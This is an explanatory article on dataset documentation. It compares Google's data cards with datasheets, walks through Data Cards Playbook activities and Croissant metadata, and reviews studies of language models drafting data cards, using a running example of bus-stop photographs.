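The other lines lead to different questions, such as how many records came with consent (under "factuals") and which changes to the data the terms allow (under "transformations"). For example, a person who agreed to the use of a photograph may not have agreed to a label describing their mobility. Under "n=1", the producers can provide a copy of the consent form. Some cells stay empty because no sensible question fits them. The completed grid in the paper has 21 questions about consent, while the datasheet list has two.

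Teams can also use OFTEn to check a finished card. They place the existing answers in the grid and look for gaps, which may lead to changes in the dataset as well as the card. Use by other people has its own stage, so the producers can record problems they hear about after release there. Google Research's workshop guide, *OFTEn Lens Brainstorm*, has teams sort the questions they have already thought of into the five stages to find neglected stages and duplicate questions.

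A team that skips this exercise could easily overlook consent. None of the 31 themes mentions it by name, and Google Research's web template has no block for it. The transport authority could fill in every block without stating whether the people at the bus stops had consented. A producer working through the datasheet questions could leave consent out only by deliberately skipping a question about it.

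### Compared with a datasheet

Pushkarna and colleagues present data cards as a complement to datasheets. The two formats share much of their content but differ in how producers write them and how readers find information in them.

| | Datasheet | Data card |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 50 questions; the two original examples run to four and six pages | The blank template fills 30 pages; the two finished examples run to three and five pages |
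| Order | Roughly follows the stages of the dataset's life | Themes down the page, with detail increasing across each row |
| Comparability | Mostly prose answers to questions that teams may adapt | Fixed choices and matching blocks, though teams may add, change or remove blocks |
| Intended reader | People who create datasets and people who use them | People who use, review or make decisions about a dataset and have access to technical expertise |

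The finished cards are hardly shorter than the datasheets. If the cards are quicker to read, it is because their layout lets a reader skip most of the page. But producers have a much longer blank form to fill in. Much of its length comes from instructions, sample answers and conditional sections, though producers still have to work out which parts apply.

The two formats order their content differently because they serve different purposes. Gebru and colleagues group a datasheet's questions by stage, which suits producers but is less convenient for a reader who wants to know about the people in a dataset, because the relevant answers are spread over several groups. A data card puts the main facts about those people in one section, although details of their consent might be elsewhere or missing.

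Gebru and colleagues tried to avoid yes-or-no questions. Pushkarna and colleagues agree that one-word answers have little value on their own, but put these questions first because they help readers find their way around. Both positions are reasonable, since a datasheet guards better against lazy producers and a data card is easier to use for readers in a hurry.

In *GEMv2*, Gehrmann, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) applied the layout to 40 datasets for testing text-generation programs. Their web viewer starts with a short section on the most important facts, including languages, licence and personal information. Below it, three columns hold the answers to the telescope, periscope and microscope questions. The team sorted the questions by the expected length of the answer, which is simpler than judging what kind of knowledge each one requires.

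Because the answers were structured, the researchers could count them across datasets. They found 22 datasets with Creative Commons licences and eight restricted to non-commercial use. Producers reported that personal information was unlikely to be present or definitely absent in 20 datasets, and likely or definitely present in ten. Extracting these figures from 40 prose datasheets would have taken much longer.

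But identical tags didn't always have the same meaning. The producers of two datasets wrote that their data contained no personal information because it came from public-domain material, such as Wikipedia. Producers of several other datasets also used only public-domain material but reported that personal information was likely. Gehrmann and colleagues suspected confusion about the definition, which is understandable, since a Wikipedia biography is both public and full of facts about a person. Unless producers share a definition, a reader who filters for datasets without personal information may keep one set of biographies and reject another.

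Gebru and colleagues hoped datasheets might be valuable to people whose data is in a dataset and to communities affected by models built from it. Data cards are less suitable for these readers unless they can consult an expert. A passenger at the bus stop who wanted to know what the authority had done with a photograph would probably need a plainer document than either format provides.

### Stopping at the summary

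The weakness of a layered design is that a reader who stops at the summary misses the caveats. If Pang and Lee's film reviews had a data card, a hurried reader would see that the dataset contains 2,000 reviews labelled positive or negative and might download it immediately. The template's block on exclusion criteria is a suitable place to record that Pang and Lee discarded the lukewarm reviews, but it is at the right-hand end of a row in the provenance section, several pages into the blank form. Someone can skim a datasheet just as carelessly, but a card's layout gives readers more reason to think they have seen what matters.

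The finished card for photographs of people has the same problem. In its row on human attributes, the left-hand answer is just "Age" and "Gender", so a reader could easily conclude that the dataset records people's actual ages and the genders they identify with. On the right, the producers explain that the gender labels are outsiders' judgements of how people present themselves, based only on what is visible in a photograph. Elsewhere in the section, they add that the age labels are also annotators' impressions.

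Those producers reduced the risk by putting a warning where a hurried reader would see it. On the first page, the left-hand answer on safety of use is "Conditional Use", with a note that some applications are unsafe. The same row lists gender and age classification as unsafe. Other producers could display their most serious caveats as prominently. For the bus-stop photographs, the left-hand answer could be "visible mobility aids, as judged by annotators" instead of "disability", which could remain as a search tag.

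This only works if the producers can predict which caveat will matter. The transport authority would probably put its warning about identifying disabled people on the left. It might leave the two days outside the clinic on the right as a minor detail of the collection process, though they could be the most important fact in the card for an engineer testing software on those photographs. Moving every caveat to the left would not solve the problem, because the summary would then be as long as the details.

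How often readers stop too soon is unknown. Pushkarna and colleagues observed that people examined topics related to their own jobs more closely and asked increasingly specific questions about them, which suggests that readers look for detail on subjects they know. But a caveat can easily fall outside the reader's field, as the ethics reviewer's concern about legible signs would for most engineers. The paper gives no figures for how far across a row people read, or how many would have changed their minds if they had read to the end.

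## How does the Data Cards Playbook revise a template?

Readers can compare data cards only if the producers answered the same questions, but producers at Google often answered different ones. Over 24 months, Pushkarna and colleagues worked with 12 teams on 22 cards, for datasets ranging from images and audio to linked tables. Producers copied old cards, deleted some questions and reworded others. The Data Cards Playbook, which Google Research released in November 2022, was partly a response to these problems. It is a collection of workshop activities for designing a template, testing it, filling it in and checking the finished cards.

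### How the cards drifted apart

The researchers studied how more than 18 producers worked and interviewed ten people to check their observations. Producers tended to copy a finished card for a similar dataset instead of starting from the blank template. This saved time, but any mistakes in the old card carried over to the new one. Producers also copied some answers that were true of the first dataset but false of the second.

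Producers deleted blocks that didn't apply to their data and sometimes changed the meaning of a question to fit. Each change could be reasonable for the card it was made for, but anyone who later copied that card couldn't recover a deleted question, even if it mattered for the new dataset. When the designers improved the original template, somebody had to update the altered copies by hand. Pushkarna and colleagues call this fragmentation.

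Producers also wrote "N/A" when they were unsure of an answer, which a reader would naturally take to mean that the question didn't apply.

Imagine three teams that start with the question "How many annotators labelled each photograph?" The first team answers "3". The second changes the question to "How many annotators worked on the dataset?" and answers "12". The third doesn't know and writes "N/A". Producers usually remove the questions from a finished card, so each card shows only the title "Annotators" and an answer. The third dataset seems to have had no annotators, and the second looks the most carefully labelled, although each of its photographs may have had only one annotator.

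Copying causes the opposite error. If a fourth team copies the first card and forgets to change the "3", two different datasets look alike. This mistake is harder to notice than a missing answer because the card appears complete.

### A survey of 191 employees

Before the Playbook, the researchers tried to build one template for everyone. They merged recurring questions into a form with 31 themes and moved most questions about a particular kind of data, such as video, into optional blocks. They then surveyed 191 employees to learn which themes mattered most.

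The importance of the 31 themes was measured with MaxDiff, a method in which people see a few items at a time and choose the most and least important. It suits this problem because people who would otherwise rate every theme "very important" have to choose between them.

The rankings differed by job and by type of data, so a single short list would have left some readers without the facts they needed. Pushkarna and colleagues used the results to design the cards, but they left the rankings out of their paper and didn't say which blocks they changed. Another organisation therefore can't use the survey to decide which themes to drop and would have to ask its own readers. The researchers also concluded that producers needed a way to add and adapt questions without making cards harder to read or compare, which is roughly what the Playbook offers.

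### The four modules

*Activities*, from Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) group, lists 30 activities, three fewer than Google Research announced at the launch. Twenty should take less than an hour each. Teams can choose the activities that address their own difficulties.

| Module | Activities | What a team does |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | 12 | Works out who will read the cards and what they need to know, then writes a template |
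| Inspect | 7 | Tests the template, finds gaps and decides how producers should answer each question |
| Answer | 6 | Fills in the template for a particular dataset |
| Audit | 5 | Checks the finished card before publication and tracks cards across the organisation |

In the Playbook's Ask module, a team maps everyone who deals with its datasets, picks the most important groups of readers and can interview some of them. Participants then vote on familiar themes and discuss their disagreements before writing any questions.

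Inspect comes before Answer because a bad question is cheaper to fix before forty teams have answered it.

In Google's *Module 3*, a course version of Answer, producers list their main readers, the decisions those readers have to make, and how much detail they need. A compliance officer and an engineer may both want to know whether they can use a dataset, but the officer will look at the licence and the engineer at the technical requirements. Producers then rate any unhelpful answers from 1 (catastrophic, to be fixed before release) to 5 (not a problem). Other activities cover the causes of harmful results and the events that would require updating the card.

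The Audit module includes a worksheet on six common assumptions that leave gaps in an evaluation. For organisations with many cards, Google PAIR's *Telemetry at Scale* recommends tracking the use of both templates and completed cards, but notes that no single measure of success suits everyone.

### Writing the template

A team without a clear purpose can start with Google PAIR's *Your Data Card Brief*, which takes about 35 minutes. Participants spend five minutes on each of four lists:

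1. three goals for their datasets
2. three goals for their data cards
3. three circumstances that would count as success
4. three circumstances in which the cards would be a "wasted investment"

They spend the last 15 minutes turning the lists into a short brief on what they hope to achieve, how they would measure it, and what they have deliberately left out.

The fourth list is probably the most valuable because it gives the team a way to recognize failure. The transport authority with the bus-stop photographs, for example, might decide that its card has failed if engineers still have to phone the office to find out where staff took the pictures. It could then check for such calls a year later.

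Next, the team assembles the questions. Google PAIR's *Agent Information Journeys* starts with a decision that a reader has to make, along with the facts and questions that lead to it. The team turns each topic that readers care about into a section title and orders the questions under it from broad ("telescopes") to fine-grained ("microscopes"). The team has 15 minutes for each topic.

This usually produces too many questions. Google Research suggests merging overlapping questions, even across topics, and turning similar broad questions into a single list of choices. A question can also be conditional. In the worked example, about a dataset's publishers, producers explain the creators' role only if the creators and publishers are different people.

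Conditions are a partial remedy for deleted questions, because the question stays in the template and each producer decides whether it applies.

### Inspecting the template

In Google PAIR's *Three Buckets*, a team sorts the template's questions into three groups: those that software can answer alone, those that software can answer but people need to explain, and those that people have to answer themselves. The team spends 20 minutes on each group and also writes guidelines for answering each question.

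For the bus-stop photographs, software could count the files and the people in each age group, but someone would have to add that annotators had guessed the ages. Only the staff could explain why they took so many photographs outside one clinic. Google PAIR recommends including readers in the discussion. Pushkarna and colleagues report that readers at Google strongly opposed automating answers that contained assumptions or reasons, though producers often requested more automation.

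In Google PAIR's *OFTEn Distribution* activity, the team checks how a template's questions are spread across the five stages of a dataset's life in the OFTEn planning tool. It assigns every question to a stage, separates those that clearly belong there from those that only might, counts both, and lists what is missing. A template with 40 questions might have 14 about planning, 15 about the collected data, 8 about processing, 2 about examples and 1 about how people have used the dataset. The team would probably want to add a question about problems that users had reported.

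There is no target number of questions for each stage, which is sensible because one good question can be as useful as five narrow ones. The activity may take longer than teams expect. Google PAIR lists it as taking less than half an hour, but the worksheet allows 25 minutes for each stage, or just over two hours in total unless small groups work in parallel.

The team scores usability with Google PAIR's *Heuristics Evaluation*, which has four broad standards, each with three criteria. The team scores every criterion from 0 to 10 and adds comments.

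| Standard | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Intelligible | Producers understand the questions, find them relevant and can answer most of them without confusion |
| Comprehensive | The questions cover every stage, provide useful context and make clear how much detail is required |
| Consistent | The template uses standard terms, has a logical order and gives each term a single meaning |
| Concise | Producers can quickly see what each question is for and which facts matter most, without losing important context |

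The maximum score is 120, but the comments matter more than the total. A template that scored 0 on whether each term has a single meaning, and full marks on everything else, would still get 110. Yet if it used "annotators" to mean the number per photograph in one place and the whole workforce in another, producers would give misleading answers.

In Google PAIR's *Data Test your Template*, a team chooses two or three representative datasets, sets a deadline and gives its template to the people responsible for the datasets. As they fill it in, they keep a "friction log" of every point at which they get stuck. This is a better check than having the team score its own template, which it can rate highly because it already knows what the questions are supposed to mean.

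Afterwards, the team reviews the logs and plots its observations by whether they were successes and whether they led to a concrete outcome. Google PAIR's examples of outcomes include the release of a card and the removal of a dataset from production. The results will depend on which datasets the team picks. For example, a team that picks three collections of photographs wouldn't discover that a question makes no sense for audio.

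### Five ways to judge a card

Each of Google's early cards had two reviewers who didn't know the dataset but were usually skilled with data or familiar with the subject. Their comments were often too speculative to act on. One reviewer thought two of the listed applications were easy to understand but was "not sure about" another, which gave the producers little idea of what to change.

In a three-day study, 30 experts from 16 teams could not name an exemplary piece of documentation, though they quickly gave examples of terrible ones. Pushkarna and colleagues decided that reviewers needed criteria for judging a card separately from the dataset it described.

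With colleagues in various roles, they collected 98 concepts that people used to assess datasets and documentation. They set aside 21 about usability and user experience, grouped the other 77 into 20 clusters, and sorted the clusters into five dimensions:

- **Accountability:** have the producers taken responsibility for the dataset and explained their decisions?
- **Utility:** can readers tell whether the dataset suits their task?
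- **Quality:** does the card describe how rigorous and complete the dataset is, in terms that many readers can understand?
- **Impact:** does it prepare readers for the good and bad consequences of using the data?
- **Risk:** does it explain known dangers and limitations, and offer enough advice for readers to weigh them?

A card can do well on all five even if its dataset is flawed. For example, a card that clearly describes unreliable labels gives readers what they need to reject the dataset.

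Reviewers rate each dimension separately as poor, borderline, average, good or outstanding. (Google PAIR's *Dimensions Rubric* has "solid" instead of "good".) They also have to give evidence for each rating and recommend next steps. One reviewer rated a card's utility as average because it explained how to get access to the data but not which uses were suitable. The card mentioned that the dataset was for evaluating a certain model but didn't say what the model did, so the reviewer recommended explaining that and adding examples of suitable uses.

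Reviewers found it easier to give structured feedback this way, and several felt more confident in their assessments. That doesn't show the assessments were more accurate. The paper doesn't report how often two reviewers gave the same card the same rating, which would be a useful first check.

A team can apply the same dimensions to a blank template. In Google PAIR's *Dimensions Evaluation*, participants spend 15 minutes on each dimension, noting which questions support it and what is missing. They also estimate, on two five-point scales, how much data skill and subject knowledge a reader would need to reach a conclusion. If understanding the answers about risk requires expertise in both, a company lawyer probably won't get much from them.

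### Revising one question

Suppose the transport authority's template has the question "How did the producers collect the data?" The staff answer, truthfully, that they photographed people at bus stops in the spring.

An engineer reviewing the card wants to test whether software detects passengers with wheelchairs, frames or canes. The answer doesn't help, so the engineer rates the card's utility as poor, giving as evidence that there is no way to tell whether the relevant photographs come from many places or only a few. The recommended next step is to break the collection down by group. Google's course also recommends analysing subgroups separately to reveal gaps, such as a lack of night-time photographs.

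The authority could fix this card by adding a sentence, but other producers would keep giving the same vague answer. It therefore changes the template, which takes two attempts.

| Version | Question | Answer for passengers with mobility aids |
|---|---|---|
| Original | How did the producers collect the data? | Staff photographed people at bus stops in the spring. |
| First revision | For each group that users may want to test separately, how many photographs are there, and from how many stops and days? | 120 photographs from 14 stops on 16 days |
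| Second revision | For each group that users may want to test separately, how many records are there, and what share comes from the largest single source, such as a place, a speaker or a website? Explain any share above half. | 120 photographs, 75 per cent of them from one stop. Staff spent two days outside a rehabilitation clinic to find enough examples. |

The first revision is arguably worse than the original, although the numbers in its answer make it look better. A reader told that the photographs came from 14 stops on 16 days would expect variety, and would not guess that 90 of the 120 came from one stop on two of those days.

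A test on another dataset reveals a second problem. The authority also has recordings of station announcements, and the person documenting them writes in the friction log that "stops and days" is meaningless for audio. The important fact about these recordings is that one announcer made most of them. The second revision works for both datasets and produces a percentage that readers can compare. Software can calculate the percentage and staff write the explanation, so the question belongs in the middle bucket.

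The engineer might now rate the card's utility as solid. The photographs haven't changed, but the engineer knows to collect more before trusting a test.

A second reviewer, concerned with risk, may be less happy with the new answer, because it draws attention to the clinic and adds to the privacy problem with the legible stop names. A revision that improves one dimension can make another worse, so reviewers should rate the whole card again after a change.

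### Tailored or comparable?

Not every question is as easy to generalise as the authority's, and one card in the original study shows why. A Google team built a dataset for research on fairness in computer vision, with 100,000 boxes drawn around people in 30,000 images. Nearly 40 per cent of the labels for apparent age were "unknown", and the reviewers couldn't tell whether this was acceptable.

Further discussion showed that such levels were fairly typical of similar datasets. Many of the people were too small to judge, since 30 per cent of the boxes covered less than 1 per cent of the image. The producers added a section on box sizes, with charts. The section was useful to readers, and the standard template had no place for it.

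However, in a preprint of their paper, Pushkarna and colleagues cite this project as a case in which changes to individual fields fragmented the template and lost its original intent. The template's flexibility let the team explain its unknown ages, but it also made the team's card less like the others.

One objective of Google's course on the Playbook is to make cards comparable. But in the Playbook's *Value Additions*, from Google PAIR, teams look for places where a finished card departs from its template, because these can reveal what is distinctive about the dataset. They consider unusual methods, procedures, performance results, the reasons for decisions, and alternatives the producers rejected.

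The two aims are easier to reconcile if teams add questions instead of changing existing ones. Readers can still compare two datasets' licences or sources after a team adds a section on box sizes, but rewording a question about annotators makes the answers misleading. A shared core with optional additions would preserve most of the benefits of both. The drawback is length, since nobody can remove a useless core question without affecting every other card. The problem was also partly technical, because Google's templates were ordinary shared documents that anyone could edit. Digital forms can give designers more control.

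Even if one company's cards shared a core, they still wouldn't be comparable with another company's. Pushkarna and colleagues suggest that agreed content standards could encourage wider adoption in the industry. They acknowledge in their conclusion that they still need a more principled way to adapt templates "without compromising comparability".

### Evidence that revision helps

Pushkarna and colleagues describe the evidence for data cards as "qualitative and anecdotal". They report that each new card became more usable as they responded to feedback, but they had no comparison group of teams working without their help. The 22 cards also cannot serve as a test of the finished Playbook, because Google built it partly from the experience of making them.

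The paper's second case study covered a set of biographies for testing translation software. Documenting the set took about 20 hours and led the team to reconsider some design decisions, which delayed the project but, in the researchers' judgement, produced a better dataset. This is encouraging evidence that documentation makes producers reflect. The team didn't try both the original template and a revised one, so the case study doesn't show that a revised template works better.

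Readers of the computer-vision card also said it was useful and asked for templates for their own work, and more Google employees began writing cards voluntarily. This suggests demand, but it doesn't show that their cards were accurate, since people may adopt a format because it is convenient or fashionable.

Google Research describes two groups that used the activities. A data operations team used an early version to make its own template, which it then used throughout dataset creation to take requests from researchers, track progress, gather information from annotation companies and manage approvals. A health data group with a more advanced version interviewed the people involved in its project, then used voting to rule out standard questions and find unusual ones that its managers needed. Both accounts show that busy teams could fit the activities into their work, but neither includes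 measurements of the cards before and after the activities.

Google Research reports that the team behind GEMv2, the collection of text-generation datasets with a three-column viewer, also used Playbook activities to identify improvements on all the dimensions. But Google Research thanks Sebastian Gehrmann, *GEMv2*'s first author, for contributing to the Playbook, so this is not an independent evaluation.

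An impartial test of a revised template would be fairly simple to design. Researchers with no stake in the Playbook could give some producers the original template and others the revised one, with the same datasets to document. The researchers could then count false answers, misused "N/A"s and deleted questions. Other people, not told which template the producers had used, could try to choose a suitable dataset from the finished cards. The revised template would have to prevent enough errors or save enough reading time to justify the hours spent in workshops.

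### Is the Playbook still maintained?

The Playbook seems to be inactive. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the Playbook's code repository last changed on 31 May 2024. The repository was still open in a record from 5 July 2025, but an automated check on 11 August found that it had been archived on GitHub, so people can read and copy the files but not change them.

Some of Google's pages are out of date about whether the Playbook is still being developed. The repository's front page, *Data Cards Playbook* by Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Nanas (2021), still has a notice that the project is under active development, and its section for frequently asked questions is marked "Coming Soon". A footer on Google Research's website has a similar notice. The homepage presents the Playbook as a historical example, which fits the repository's record better.

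The worksheets are still usable, and their Creative Commons licence lets others adapt and share them. A team starting with them in 2026 should save its own copy and plan to fix any faults itself.

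## What do authoring forms and automatic drafting change?

Google's early data cards were written in Google Docs, which let several people work on a card together and kept a history of every change. But Pushkarna and colleagues list the format among the limitations of their work. Producers could answer only with text, tables and images, and the researchers couldn't add the automation that producers kept requesting. Anyone could also reword or delete a question, which is partly why the cards became less consistent with one another.

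### What a form can do

An interactive form gives its designers more control than a shared document, in which they can only write instructions and hope that producers follow them. In a form for the bus-stop photographs, questions about age and disability could appear only after the transport authority's staff report that the data includes people. The form could also offer a fixed list of maintenance statuses, block publication of a card without a licence, and count the photographs automatically. It could then export the answers as a structured file that a catalogue can search.

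These controls can backfire. A producer who doesn't know the answer to a required question may invent one to get to the next page, so the form should accept "unknown". Hiding follow-up questions is safe only if the earlier answer is right. If the authority's staff reason that bus stops are public places and report that the photographs contain no personal information, the form will hide the follow-up question that might have led them to mention the 700 legible stop names.

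Contributors to GEM, a collection of text-generation datasets, used to fill in a text template and look up the instructions in a separate guide. In 2022, Gehrmann and colleagues released a form that includes instructions for each question and can load an existing card for updating. Progress bars show how much of the card and of each section the contributor has answered. A question about the kind of personal information in the dataset appears only if the contributor says the dataset might contain some. The contributor writes the content, and the software turns it into a structured file, a text version for the repository and a web page.

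Contributors wrote GEM's cards during a month-long hackathon, and the organisers then took over maintenance. The hackathon is good evidence that people could complete the cards, but not that they gave better answers than they would have on the old template. The progress bars don't show this either, since a vague answer presumably advances them as far as a precise one.

GEM's cards also show why a "no" sometimes needs a follow-up question, since the explanation helps readers judge whether the answer is reliable. Twelve producers explained why they had reported little or no risk of personal information. Seven said they had restricted the format or subject of the data, two said they had simulated it, and one said crowd workers had been told to leave such information out. The other two said their data was in the public domain, which doesn't rule out personal information.

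A better form doesn't help much if producers start filling it in too late. In both of Google's case studies, the team wrote its card after finishing the dataset, which made documentation seem like much more work. Pushkarna and colleagues recommend writing the card alongside the dataset and connecting it to the systems that process the data. If the authority added 500 photographs, the total on the card would update automatically, but someone would still have to explain where they came from.

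### Other authoring tools

Hugging Face began in 2021 with a text-file template, which was simpler than a form and again came with a separate guide. Every section contained the words "More Information Needed" until somebody replaced them. McMillan-Major and colleagues chose this placeholder to encourage both authors and other community members to fill the gaps, because they knew that the person who adds a dataset to the platform may not have made it and so may not have all the answers. The placeholder is also less misleading than a misused "N/A", because readers can see that something is missing.

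Hugging Face's tools can now generate metadata from a dataset's files, but this metadata describes only the dataset's structure, according to *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026). Dataset authors still have to explain its purpose, sources and limitations.

DescribeML is a formal notation for describing datasets. Dataset creators write it using a plug-in for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. According to *Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets* (2024), search engines such as Google Dataset Search can easily index the result. Programmers may find this convenient, but the person who knows most about consent or labelling may not be a programmer. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues also object that the plug-in assumes a dataset goes through a straightforward sequence of stages, which is not how data work usually goes.

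Microsoft's Open Datasheets, which *AI Cards* (2024) describes as a metadata framework for open datasets, is also machine-readable. Its designers hope automation will help them check datasets against their responsible AI policies. A program could flag a missing licence, for example, but people would still have to make decisions that depend on an organisation's policies.

Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues reviewed 51 documentation tools, of which 25 depended on manual input, 17 were partly automated and nine were fully automated. Designers of such tools have seldom worked closely with the people who use them. For 30 of the 51, the designers didn't mention involving users or other stakeholders. They involved stakeholders in ten cases, and built the stakeholders' suggestions into the tool in only two.

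### Croissant, a common format

A catalogue can combine records from different tools only if the records use the same names for the same facts. Croissant is a common format for this purpose. It extends Schema.org, a vocabulary that websites use to describe their contents to search engines. The dataset-sharing sites Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML now support Croissant, and some conferences require it.

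*Croissant* (2024) divides a record into four layers:

- **Metadata:** the dataset's name, description, version and similar facts.
- **Resources:** the source files.
- **Structure:** how to combine the files into records, for instance by matching each photograph with its row in a table of labels.
- **Semantics:** how a machine-learning program should interpret the data, for instance which field is the label.

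*A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (Jain, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) describes an extension to Croissant covering topics such as data collection and labelling, biases, and effects on society. Arda and colleagues count 30 fields in Croissant 1.1, excluding the description of the files, with ten core fields and 20 from the responsible-AI extension.

A shortened and simplified record for the bus-stop photographs might look like this:

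```json
{
  "@type": "sc:Dataset",
  "name": "Bus-stop passengers",
  "description": "Photographs of people waiting at bus stops",
  "creator": "Transport authority",
  "license": "Universities and public transport bodies only",
  "distribution": {
    "@type": "cr:FileSet",
    "encodingFormat": "image/jpeg",
    "includes": "*.jpg"
  },
  "rai:dataCollectionTimeframe": "Spring",
  "rai:personalSensitiveInformation": "Apparent age group, visible mobility aids, legible stop names",
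  "rai:dataBiases": "75% of photographs showing a mobility aid come from one stop",
  "rai:dataUseCases": "Training and testing software that detects waiting passengers"
}
```

Software could generate the "distribution" part from the files. The lines that begin with "rai" belong to the extension and contain ordinary prose in labelled fields. A program can easily check whether the field on biases is empty, but not whether the answer is true or leaves out something important.

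People can also interpret the same field name differently. Arda and colleagues had people check Croissant records, and the checkers disagreed systematically about the "publisher" field. Some took it to mean the site that hosts the data, some the conference or journal, and others the authors' institution. A catalogue that filtered by publisher would mix all three.

The format also can't supply information that nobody recorded. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues point out that the extension's labelling fields, which cover the annotators' demographics, instructions and devices, assume that an institution stores this information systematically. If the authority hired a labelling company that didn't record its workers' ages, that field will stay empty however good the software is.

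### Files, papers and memories

Software that drafts documentation can use the data files and whatever people have written about them. Some answers are in neither.

| Where the answer is | Example from the bus-stop dataset | How to get it |
|---|---|---|
| In the files | The number of photographs with each label | Software counts them |
| In a paper, web page or project record | The instructions for labelling mobility aids | A language model finds the passage and a person checks it |
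| In the producers' memories | Why staff chose that particular clinic | Someone asks the staff |

Arda and colleagues measured how much of a Croissant record is available in published papers. They examined 602 papers that introduce datasets, most chosen for their popularity on Hugging Face. On average, a paper contained the information for 19.2 of the 30 fields, so even a flawless program that read only the paper would leave about 11 fields empty. The gaps were very uneven. These figures for some of the fields come from the 102 papers whose records people checked.

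| Field | Share of papers with an answer |
|---|---|
| Intended uses | 100% |
| Limitations | 95% |
| Known biases | 74% |
| Maintenance plan | 51% |
| Annotators' demographics | 43% |
| Sensitive personal information | 30% |
| Dates of collection | 26% |
| Licence | 24% |
| Handling of missing data | 13% |

A licence missing from the paper may well be on the dataset's web page, so a program that reads both would do better. The collection dates could be in an old email or nowhere at all. If a model guessed them from the date of the paper, readers could not tell the guess from a real answer. Leaving a field empty is therefore often right, and a good test has to reward it.

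### CardGen and its test cards

*Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (2024) describes CardGen, an early system that used a language model to write cards from papers and code repositories. To compare its output with human-written cards, the designers collected the cards for the 10,000 most downloaded models and the 10,000 most downloaded datasets on Hugging Face in October 2023. Every card in their final collection has links to a paper and a code repository. The collection contains 4,829 model cards but only 328 data cards.

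Most of the data cards were incomplete and hard to read. The designers picked 300 for evaluation by their number of words and sections. This was practical but favoured long cards over accurate ones, so a draft's agreement with one of these cards is weak evidence that the draft is good.

*Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets* reports experiments with systems of that period, in which most of the false statements were distortions of something in the source rather than pure inventions. The model sometimes confused the legal terms of the article about a dataset with those of the dataset. This mistake is easy to make, and it is serious because many articles are free to share while the data they describe is not.

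### MetaGAI: faithful but incomplete

*MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, with 2,541 sets of documents. Each set has a paper, a code repository and a Hugging Face page about the same model or dataset. The tested models had to write a card from the paper alone.

The reference cards draw on all three sources, but language models wrote these cards too. One model picked out relevant passages, three small models wrote drafts, and two larger ones checked and merged the drafts. Two doctoral students rated a sample of 100 cards without knowing which system had produced each one. They rated the edited versions 0.6 to 0.8 points higher than an unedited draft on a five-point scale.

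Zhang and colleagues define completeness as the share of the fields filled in the reference card that the draft also fills. They had three other language models rate the quality of 500 drafts from 1 to 5 on faithfulness to the sources, relevance, accuracy, consistency and usefulness. These are some of the results for data cards:

| Model | Average quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 4.30 | 70% |
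| GPT-5-Mini | 4.06 | 56% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 3.83 | 51% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3.72 | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.06 | 39% |

The best model was mostly faithful to the paper but left out 30 per cent of the fields. Across all the models, drafts were over 70 per cent complete for explicit facts, such as a model's basic details, but under 50 per cent complete for ethics and maintenance. Drafts tended to hedge with words like "suggests" and "implying" where the reference cards named a specific licence. Every model did worse on data cards than on model cards, probably because many papers mention their data only in passing.

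The omissions could mean that the facts weren't in the paper. To check, Zhang and colleagues gave the best model all three sources for 100 cards. The students' ratings hardly changed, with one rising by 0.018 points and the other falling by 0.021. The researchers conclude that the model struggles to find and combine scattered facts in long documents. This is plausible, but the test is indirect because the ratings measured the quality of the cards, not how many fields they filled. Extra material may even make the output worse. *Less Is More?* (2026) tests descriptions that models write with progressively more information about a dataset, and its subtitle is "When Dataset Context Hurts LLM-Generated Dataset Descriptions".

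The ranking may not be reliable. The winning model had also picked out the passages for the reference cards, which may have favoured it, and one of the judges belongs to its model family. Judging a card is difficult even for people. The two students' ratings correlated at only 0.44, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and one model judge's ratings did not correlate significantly with one student's.

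### CroissantMiner: checking 30 fields

Arda and colleagues gave people a larger role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 filled in all 30 Croissant fields from each paper. Twenty-two volunteers then compared the answers for 102 of the papers with the text, and at least three people rated each answer.

The volunteers judged the model's answers fully correct in 83.4 per cent of ratings. Of the remaining ratings, 43 per cent were for incomplete answers and 19.5 per cent for information in the wrong field. Only 9.7 per cent, or about 1.6 per cent of all ratings, were for invented content. The volunteers replaced 376 of 3,060 answers, nearly four per record.

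The main test covered 24 systems and 88 of the checked papers. Each system had to fill in the whole record, leaving a field empty if the paper didn't have the answer. Fixed rules scored the core fields, while another language model scored the longer responsible-AI answers and gave partial credit for near misses. Scores could range from 0 to 1.

| Model, reading the paper in one pass | Core fields | Responsible-AI fields | Overall |
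|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.752 | 0.687 | 0.709 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.676 | 0.711 | 0.699 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.653 | 0.671 | 0.665 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 0.698 | 0.601 | 0.634 |
| Llama 4 Scout 17B | 0.506 | 0.334 | 0.391 |

Some answers earned partial credit, and answers in several core fields had to match exactly, so a score of 0.709 doesn't mean that 71 per cent of the answers were right. Stronger models are now available, so the results probably understate what current software can do.

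Arda and colleagues tried four ways of dividing the job into several steps, including one with five specialised prompts for different groups of fields and one in which the model decided for itself what to look up. All four did worse than a single reading of the whole paper with all three leading models they tested, and cost between 1.2 and 7.8 times as much. With a single reading, Sonnet 4.6 left blank 2.4 per cent of the responsible-AI fields that could be answered from the paper, compared with 10.9 to 14.8 per cent for the four divided approaches. Sometimes the model had found the information using one specialised prompt but put it in another field.

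### Who should write the reasons?

Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets because they want producers to reflect on their choices. Producers often want automation, which could save them time. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues cite an estimate that creating a template for FactSheets, another documentation format, takes six to 24 hours. They also cite a claim that DataDoc Analyzer, a program that extracts facts about datasets from papers, can process a new document in about a minute. At Google, people liked the idea of automatic charts, tables and analysis results, but readers did not want assumptions and reasons to be automated.

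One compromise is to let software supply the facts while people supply the reasons. This is clearly right for simple counts, because a program is less likely to make a mistake than a person counting 2,000 photographs by hand, and doing the count wouldn't make that person more thoughtful.

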